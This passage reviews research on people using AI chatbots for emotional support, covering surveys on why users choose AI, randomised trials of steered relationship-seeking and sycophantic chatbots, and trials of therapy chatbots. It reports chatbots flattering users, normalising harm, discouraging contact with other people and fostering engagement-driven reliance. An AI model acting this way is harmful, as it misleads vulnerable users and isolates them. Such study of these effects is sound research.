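Most respondents (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had gone the whole year without professional care. When asked why they had turned to AI rather than a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry someone, and 53.0% said they feared judgment or misunderstanding. Far fewer said that they could not afford professional support (30.7%) or could not get it soon enough (29.2%). Not wanting to burden or worry someone was also the most common choice for the single most important reason, though only 17.8% chose it.

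Only 40.1% of these respondents said they had no one they trusted, so many did have someone but didn't want to burden them. One respondent, who was in therapy at the time, used AI to get through panic attacks for this reason. Another expected people to want "usefulness as payment" for giving emotional support.

More than a quarter of respondents (27.7%) thought their concern wasn't serious enough for a professional, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told one. One respondent in the second group was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, who would have been left alone if the respondent had been admitted to hospital.

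### When care costs too much or comes too late

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, put much more weight on lack of access to care. They interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for their mental or emotional health, and eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants described unreliable insurance, waits of several months and therapy that ended when they no longer had a job. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even a reduced rate from the online service BetterHelp. Another had moved to the United States and lacked the money and contacts to find a therapist there.

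Few of the participants had sought emotional support. Most began with work, study or planning, and over time the conversations turned to their relationships and fears. Vecchione and colleagues call this relational drift, a term they take from earlier work. One participant could not remember how it had started, and noticed it only after wondering "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Unlike someone who chooses to download a therapy app and may read a warning first, someone who drifts into emotional support never decides to seek it. A notice at sign-up that the product isn't a therapist may therefore come months before it is relevant.

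The two studies differ on access largely because they had different participants and asked different questions. Seven in ten of Varadarajan's respondents already had treatment, so a lack of it could hardly be their main reason for using AI, while several of Vecchione's participants had lost a therapist or never found one. The survey question also asked why people had chosen AI over a person, which invites answers about people, and Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge listing more interpersonal reasons than access reasons. This makes it hard to interpret one of their headline comparisons, in which 49.0% named an interpersonal reason as most important and 18.8% named a barrier to care. Comparing single items is fairer, and respondents still ticked burden twice as often as cost.

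Both studies found that people worry about burdening others. One of Vecchione's participants worried that friends get tired of someone who is always complaining. Another didn't want to be a burden, despite believing that loved ones would never see them as one.

In a representative sample, the two kinds of reason were closer in frequency. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 22% of US adults said they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, and 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. Speed was a more common reason than either, at 28%. These answers concern health of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about emotional support.

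Britain offers a partial test of how much price matters, because the National Health Service (NHS) provides free therapy. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety, OCD and post-traumatic stress disorder, but excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. One woman, in the middle of a family conflict, had heard that she would wait four months or more for help. Another could join an NHS waiting list or pay and still wait about two weeks. Free care still meant a wait, while ChatGPT was available even at two in the morning. Interviewees also talked about not wanting to burden other people. A man whose father had cancer told ChatGPT his worries every day so that he wouldn't add to his father's.

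Volpato and colleagues recruited a healthier group of 24 frequent users, mostly in the UK and not taking medication for their mental health. All 24 mentioned convenience. One called the chatbot "simpler than doing several Google searches", so for some people it is an alternative to a search engine or an unavailable friend more than to a therapist.

Vecchione and colleagues go further and argue that companies design chatbots to deepen a reliance that starts with gaps in care. Their participants complained that every chat ended in more questions, and one told a chatbot to stop asking and got another reply. Accounts from eighteen users are good evidence of what using the product was like, but they can't establish why a company built it that way. The researchers also disclose that they began with the view that existing AI governance was inadequate for this kind of use.

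### What people tell a chatbot and keep from others

One of the British interviewees, a man who described himself as sensitive and quiet, found sexual anxiety very hard to raise with a counsellor or even a doctor, and thought it easier to raise with Microsoft's Copilot. Another had deliberately withheld things from his therapist that he felt free to tell ChatGPT. A third talked to ChatGPT about thoughts he considered too stupid to tell anyone else. Vecchione's participants disclosed diagnoses, trauma, money troubles and fights with partners, often while using the chatbot for something else. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions and found that people also raised questions of faith and the meaning of life.

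Some of these topics are shameful to the speaker, while others, like the son's fears about his father, would upset the listener. Even a chatbot that is bad at support avoids both problems, because nobody is there to think less of the user or be upset.

Fear of judgment can keep people quiet even when no one is judging them. One of Vecchione's participants felt judged when talking to people, despite knowing that those people weren't judging. Chatbots may appeal most to those who are worst off. Volpato and colleagues cite a study of people who used AI for social anxiety. Those with severe problems trusted it because it seemed empathetic and non-judgmental, while those with milder problems were more put off by its mistakes and poor memory.

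Varadarajan's respondents said they wanted a chatbot that would not judge them but would not simply agree with them either. Of seven qualities in a chatbot, they rated honesty about its uncertainty and limits the most important. Respectful pushback came fourth and warmth last, though warmth still scored close to 4 on a five-point scale. They also firmly rejected sycophancy, which 73.8% had encountered. However, these are stated preferences. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and often described the chatbot that wrote them as honest.

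Varadarajan and colleagues point to experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient helping would be. They hypothesize that if the same is true of distress, someone who takes a worry to a chatbot instead of a sister loses a chance to find out that she wouldn't have minded. This would matter most for suicidal people, since one leading theory of suicide holds that people are more likely to want to die if they believe they are a liability to those around them. Ticking "burden" on a questionnaire indicates much less than holding that belief, which the survey didn't measure.

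A chatbot could also help people prepare to talk to a therapist. One respondent used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy sessions, but found it hard to stop and was distressed at needing it. When the man who used Copilot told his counsellor about it, she "wasn't very happy", a reaction that might lead a less confident patient to hide their chatbot use in future.

### The privacy people assume

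When users call a chatbot private, they usually mean that nobody they know will find out what they told it. That is mostly true, although one of Vecchione's participants pointed out that anyone who logged into the account could read "all of my deepest fears and insecurities".

The company behind a chatbot can read users' chats, and its terms may let it share them with others. Lawyers can also subpoena them, as Vecchione and colleagues note. By promising confidentiality, some chatbots reinforce the mistaken belief that the chats are private. In Varadarajan's survey, people who had encountered such promises more often also tended to rely on the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.28).

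Better information about data practices may not change users' attitudes or behavior much. Vecchione's participants differed widely in how much they knew about these practices, and those who knew a lot were not reliably more worried or more careful. Some chose Claude over ChatGPT for its privacy terms, or used temporary chats, but another reasoned that if companies were going to take the data anyway, she might as well get some advice out of it. Pew Research Center found that among Americans who use chatbots for health, 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not comfortable.

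### Similar benefits, higher costs for suicidal users

In Varadarajan's survey, 74.8% of people found their chatbot conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful or destabilising that often. Of the 107 who said staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to them, 65 said AI helped with this often or almost every time. Among the things chatbots did, helping people organise their thoughts had the strongest link with having put off acting on such urges.

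The researchers then compared respondents who had experienced suicidal ideation in the past year with those who had not. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of benefit, but the group with suicidal ideation reported more of what Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating behaviour, in which a chatbot encourages or normalises something harmful, discourages the user from talking to others, or reinforces an ungrounded belief. The difference was moderate, at 0.57 standard deviations. This group also scored higher on reliance (0.47), destabilising experiences (0.42) and attachment to a particular chatbot (0.35).

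Over half of respondents (54.0%) had encountered at least one harm-facilitating behaviour. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital that year. How often people sought support from AI had almost no relation to whether they encountered the behaviour, so heavy use doesn't explain the difference. Chatbots may respond worse to people who are more unwell, as some of the experiments on sad or lonely users would suggest, or very unwell people may say more things that are dangerous to agree with. A single survey that relies on people's memory of the past year can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

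To a company that tracks satisfaction, the suicidal respondents would look as content as everyone else. They also made up 70% of the roughly 33 people whose only support was AI.

### Crisis referral and the wish for a human

Chatbots apply crisis referral more dependably than any other safeguard. In the survey, 89.1% of respondents had received a suggestion to contact a professional or a crisis service, and nearly all of them approved of it. Yet people who had received more of these suggestions were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, but the margin of error (0.66 to 1.86) was too wide to rule out a real effect. Referral also had no detectable link with contacting a trusted person or delaying action on an urge.

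Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person, and it predicted contact with a professional more strongly than professional referral did. Part of this may reflect who had friends to call, since a chatbot is probably more likely to suggest a friend to someone who has just mentioned one. Still, the finding fits the reasons people gave. Most of these respondents already had a clinician, but many didn't feel they could rely on someone without harming that person. Professional referral does sometimes work as intended. One of Purohit and Heuer's interviewees told ChatGPT that she was very low, and found its advice to call her doctor "very helpful".

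Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people to rank six possible replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts. The favourite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. People disagreed about connecting the user to a human at once, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. To compare groups, the researchers subtracted the average rank of the three replies that offered resources or a human from the average rank of the three that continued the conversation. Scores can range from −3 to +3, and a positive score means a preference for resources or a human. People with no suicidal ideation in the past year averaged +1.30, those with any ideation averaged +0.54, and those with two or more markers of high risk averaged +0.07, which is almost no preference.

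The British interviewees took the opposite view when they imagined their own crises. One, who treated ChatGPT as a friend, said that if she were actively suicidal she would need a human immediately. Both groups were describing hypothetical situations, and neither answer predicts what would keep someone alive. But the American results suggest why a person in danger might refuse the handoff to human help that a clinician would recommend. For the respondent whose husband had Alzheimer's, a sudden connection to emergency services risked the same outcome that had made a chatbot seem safer than a doctor, and a hotline number would not have found anyone to sit with him.

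## What repeated use does to people: randomised trials and follow-up surveys

If lonely people turn to chatbots more than others do, a survey will find heavy users lonelier even if the chatbot has no effect on them. Random assignment removes this problem, because the groups start out about equally lonely.

Random assignment shows only how the conditions being compared differ in their effects. If half the participants use a friendly model and half use a cold one, the trial measures the effect of friendliness but can't show whether both groups would have been better off with no chatbot. Most trials so far have lasted two to four weeks and recruited from the general public, so they included few people in crisis. Average results can also hide large declines in a few people. Researchers usually express these averages in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. In an invented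 example, if one participant in a hundred gets worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. That would be hard to distinguish from zero even in a trial with thousands of participants.

### One chatbot at five strengths

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of these trials. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how relationship-seeking the chatbot was, meaning how far it invited a personal bond by joking, simulating feelings, claiming its own experiences and confiding in the user.

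They set this with a technique called steering. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer before producing a reply. From thousands of paired replies, one relationship-seeking and one not, the researchers computed a further list of numbers, $v$. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely, and subtracting it made the other reply more likely. In the trial, the activations $h$ at that layer became

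$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the participant's group. At zero, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) behaved as usual.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a model to drop it. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a chat, models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a pilot with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

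On standard tests, steering raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The friendlier versions were therefore probably also more sycophantic, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss their emotional lives or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

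### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can stop enjoying cigarettes and still want them.

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell and ratings of the others rose. Developers usually collect ratings for preference training after the first conversation, so they would overestimate how much users will still enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot after a month.

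Participants' desire for the chatbot didn't fade in the same way. Each week, Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in every group, and faster with those versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

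At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who each had a single session with the chatbot. Some people may have stayed out of politeness, since many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of those who did felt worse about it afterwards.

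Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45%, but 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. That label is rather strong, because the sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point could count. The comparison between groups is more useful. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. Between friendly chatbots discussing emotions and cold ones discussing policy, the difference was one person in 11.

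Engagement and attachment rose with the chatbot's friendliness (λ), peaked at a λ of around 0.5, and then fell because the most effusive version put people off. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, with newer models scoring higher than older ones. A company that kept making its chatbot friendlier until engagement stopped rising would therefore end up at roughly the level that produces the most attachment.

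### Talking about feelings

The topic of conversation had effects of its own, separate from the chatbot's manner. The table gives differences in points on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
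| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Reliance here means wishing to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said. This is milder than emotional reliance because it doesn't require neglecting other people. Emotional topics increased reliance about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner in the chatbot did, and the gap between emotional and other topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. A company could remove every simulated feeling from its chatbot and still have users who rely on it because of the topics they discuss with it.

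None of this improved participants' health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. This is strong evidence that the chatbot's manner had no large average effect on emotional health, good or bad. The friendlier versions lifted people's mood 2.5 points more than the others immediately after a chat, but this difference shrank over the month.

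People who discussed emotional topics finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy. This effect is very small. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who discussed emotional topics would have the worse score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the topic made no difference.

To find out whether emotional conversations had done harm or policy debates had done good, the researchers compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, those people's emotional health was about the same as the emotional group's and worse than the policy group's. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations probably did no direct harm but kept people from a benefit they could have had from other conversations. But people weren't randomly assigned to the single-conversation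 or month-long study. If the routine and pay of the month-long study slightly cheered up everyone in it, emotional conversations must have cancelled that improvement, which would be a small harm.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of topic. Some participants got a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest chose their own subject. The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional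 dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, after adjusting for how long each person chatted. This adjustment undermines the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked. The expressive-voice group averaged 6.2 minutes a day and the text group 4.4. Comparing a voice user and a text user who both chatted for five minutes a day therefore means comparing a relatively reluctant user with a relatively keen one. In a revised version, they reported no significant effect of any assigned condition on the four outcomes.

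Both versions report that people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer had worse outcomes. In the first version, they were lonelier, socialised less, depended on the chatbot more and had more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Participants decided how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this part of the study has the same weakness as a survey. A person whose friends have moved away might chat for longer and become lonelier without the chatbot causing either.

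"Heavy use" also means heavy only relative to other participants, who averaged 5.3 minutes a day overall. The heaviest user averaged 28. The man with OCD who sends sixty messages a night probably spends much longer than that.

### Whom people would rather confide in

Fang and colleagues also asked participants, at the start and end of the trial, whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues analysed the answers in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026). Among people who had a personal conversation every day, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own subject, preference for humans fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among people given impersonal topics. The analysis covers the same 981 people as the OpenAI and MIT trial, so it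 adds an outcome to that trial rather than replicating it. But the trial assigned people to these groups at random, which makes it likely that personal conversation caused the shift.

The same team's *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) adds two shorter experiments. Participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. They rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had asked for an AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, including those who had wanted a person.

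This change in stated preferences isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it decent has learned something true. It becomes a problem if the chatbot then replaces people who would have given better support, but stated preferences don't show whom participants went on to confide in.

### Three weeks of agreement

Kirk's friendly versions were probably sycophantic too, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy on purpose in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone. For the neutral version, a second step removed affirming language from the replies. Over three weeks, people in the chatbot groups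 had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. They also felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot over time, although it had no memory of earlier sessions. They felt no better understood by other people, and their emotional wellbeing did not differ from that of the other chatbot groups.

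They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent no less time with others. The difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small by the usual conventions but among the larger effects in these trials. The researchers' analysis suggests that people became less satisfied as the chatbot came closer to matching their friends and family in making them feel understood. In a separate one-session experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the satisfaction measure in advance only as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

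People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. The paper on that experiment, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), found no gain in wellbeing from following the advice. Users do apply some judgement. In another experiment cited in *Tailored to you*, few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. In the three-week trial, however, people meant to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice more than on the other chatbots', and that advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

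### Compared with no chatbot, a stranger or a diary

These results don't show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Some experiments suggest they would have been lonelier, at least for a while. Knowledge at Wharton described work by De Freitas and colleagues in which 15 minutes with an empathetic chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. Relief was similar when people repeated the conversation every day for a week. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, so empathy seems to have contributed.

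Over longer periods the benefit looks smaller. A study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, reported in The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), followed students in their first term at university. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became about 9% less lonely. Daily messages with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness by about 2%, the same as writing one sentence a day in a journal. Li suggests that a chatbot never gives people the chance to offer something back. Participants might also run into the fellow student on campus. A 2% reduction may still be better than nothing for someone without that alternative, such as a housebound person at three in the morning.

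In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget told Osmonbekov that chatting may sometimes prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out.

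A trial this large can find statistically significant effects that are too small for any one person to notice. The cause of the effects is also unclear, because the control group had no daily task, while the chatbot group had to think about their personal lives every day for a month. That might encourage rumination even without a chatbot. A third group that kept a diary, like the one in the student study, would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily reflection.

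In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty products. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and saw more people in person. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The difference in loneliness persisted among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after they could use AI again.

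Hardly any of these people were using ChatGPT for comfort. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations collected. Several participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to the chatbot. If that explains the result, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by being good at ordinary tasks, without flattery or simulated affection. But participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to become more sociable. The one-day group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

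People who use a chatbot because a researcher asks them to may also differ from those who seek one out. In a 21-day trial (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*), only 22% of people assigned to a companion chatbot kept using it after the study ended, while 62% of those assigned to word games kept playing. The chatbot was not habit-forming for most volunteers, but this is weaker evidence about people who start confiding in one after a bereavement.

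### What a year of surveys adds

Follow-up surveys can run for much longer than randomised trials and observe people who chose to use a chatbot. Their main difficulty is reverse causation. If chatbot users are lonely, loneliness may have led them to the chatbot rather than resulted from using it. Researchers can partly address this by surveying the same people several times and checking whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use.

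For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The results depended on the measure. When people's social use of chatbots increased, they later reported feeling lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader scale of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict any loss of connection. If both patterns are real, lonely people might enter a cycle that makes them lonelier. But the order of events doesn't prove causation, because something else, such as a divorce, could lead someone to use a chatbot and leave them isolated months later. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

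In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used the app at the start had no significant direct link with their wellbeing a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower wellbeing, but this indirect link was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations.

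The researchers attribute most of the link to heavy users spending less time with other people in person. That fits what happened when Zhao's participants gave up AI. But Zhang and colleagues measured later app use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if unhappy people had stopped seeing friends and turned to the app for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, perhaps including people who had recovered and people who had become much worse.

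### Where the designs agree

The most consistent result is that a few weeks of personal conversation with a chatbot, whether warm, sycophantic or ordinary, left people more inclined to take their problems to an AI. This appeared in three separate samples, from the trials by Kirk, Fang and Ibrahim. Across the studies, people also generally enjoyed these conversations, but none of the month-long trials found that they produced a lasting improvement in general wellbeing.

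The studies disagree about time spent with others, probably in large part because they used different comparison groups. Ibrahim's participants spent as much time with people whether their chatbot was sycophantic or neutral, but comparing two chatbots can't show whether both reduce that time. The French trial and the deactivation trial compared more AI use with less, and in both, people who used AI more spent less time with others. Average harm was small where researchers could measure it, but it would still matter if it held across a product with a billion weekly users.

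These results weaken OpenAI's case for treating return visits as a sign of benefit. In Kirk's trial, participants found the relationship-seeking versions no more helpful than the cold ones and were no healthier for using them. But they were sadder when the conversations ended and more likely to want an AI companion in future.

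## Trials of chatbots built for mental health care

Developers design purpose-built mental health chatbots to reduce symptoms, whereas the chatbots in the month-long trials of ordinary conversation had no treatment to deliver. These developers also want people to return, because someone who opens a treatment app only once is unlikely to get better.

### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot, a generative chatbot, on material based on psychotherapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 210 US adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an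 eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group used the chatbot for more than six hours on average.

Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, their anxiety symptoms by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages overstate Therabot's effect because they measure change from the start of the trial. People often volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad, and some recover without help. A comparison with people on a waiting list is fairer, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that Therabot users improved more than that group on all three kinds of symptom. But this comparison can't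 separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of expecting help and getting daily attention.

Participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Researchers use the term "therapeutic alliance" for this bond together with agreement on the goals of treatment. No group in the trial saw a human therapist, so this comparison was not randomised.

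Staff monitored the conversations. *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a vendor's blog post arguing for therapist-led tools, reports that they intervened 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times because Therabot had tried to give medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four users, though some users may have needed more than one. The trial therefore tested Therabot under staff supervision, and the researchers warn that generative chatbots can become dangerous to someone in crisis when no clinician oversees them.

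### Flourish

Flourish is an app for general wellbeing rather than treatment. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, talks it through and suggests an activity, such as journaling or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026) randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list.

By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive mood than students on the waiting list. Their loneliness fell faster, and they reported more belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and a broad measure of psychological wellbeing held steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group. Apart from positive mood, these results were only narrowly statistically significant, which calls for caution when a study measures a dozen outcomes. Depression, anxiety,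 stress and negative mood did not differ significantly between the groups.

Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that without an active comparison they can't rule out that students responded to feeling supported, or to taking part, rather than to anything specific in the app. A paper journal might have worked as well as the app, as it did in the trial of first-term students.

The evidence that students used Flourish often is also weaker than the reported average suggests. Students reported using it 3.49 days a week on average, more than the two days requested, which the researchers attribute to its "intrinsic appeal". But the averages they give for each fortnight work out at about 2.6 days a week, and only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout. Two of the researchers work for the company. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and holds shares. He also led the study of chatbots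 that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, which used Flourish as a contrasting example because it did not do this.

### Against ChatGPT

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a purpose-built chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to no intervention. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which the patient looks for a small step that would improve their situation. Both chatbot groups were supposed to complete nine sessions in three weeks, and the ChatGPT group was told to talk to it as though it were a therapy chatbot.

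On a 27-point scale, depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no intervention, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both reductions were smaller than the 3.3 points that clinicians commonly treat as the smallest meaningful improvement, and neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety, wellbeing or the effect of depression on daily life. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero, but this doesn't establish that they work equally well, because the trial was small, more than a third of participants skipped the final survey, and the margin of error would allow either to be better by two points.

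Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that a therapeutic design must reduce symptoms more than a general-purpose one. It also seems to conflict with the much larger French trial, in which the chatbot group ended up more depressed in mood. The instructions may explain some of the difference between the trials. Kuta's participants were to bring whatever was bothering them to nine sessions, whereas the French participants had a personal conversation every day whether or not they had a problem.

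### Against human care

In the largest comparison with human care, 977 distressed university students in Israel received 12 weeks of Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp or iMessage, 12 weekly sessions of group therapy, or a place on a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, reported these average scores, where higher means worse:

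| Symptom | Group | Start | 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Anxiety (0–21) | Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| Depression (0–27) | Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Depression (0–27) | Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Depression (0–27) | Waiting list | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

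Kai users finished about two points less anxious than the therapy group. Less than half of that gap came from Kai users improving. The rest came from the therapy group getting worse, by almost exactly as much as students who received nothing, which makes group therapy a weak comparison for anxiety. Each therapy group had about 20 members and met for 90 minutes, which leaves four or five minutes per person. Group therapy did help with depression, but Kai's advantage over it there was not significant by the researchers' own standard. The trial therefore supports Kai over no treatment much more firmly than it supports Kai over a therapist.

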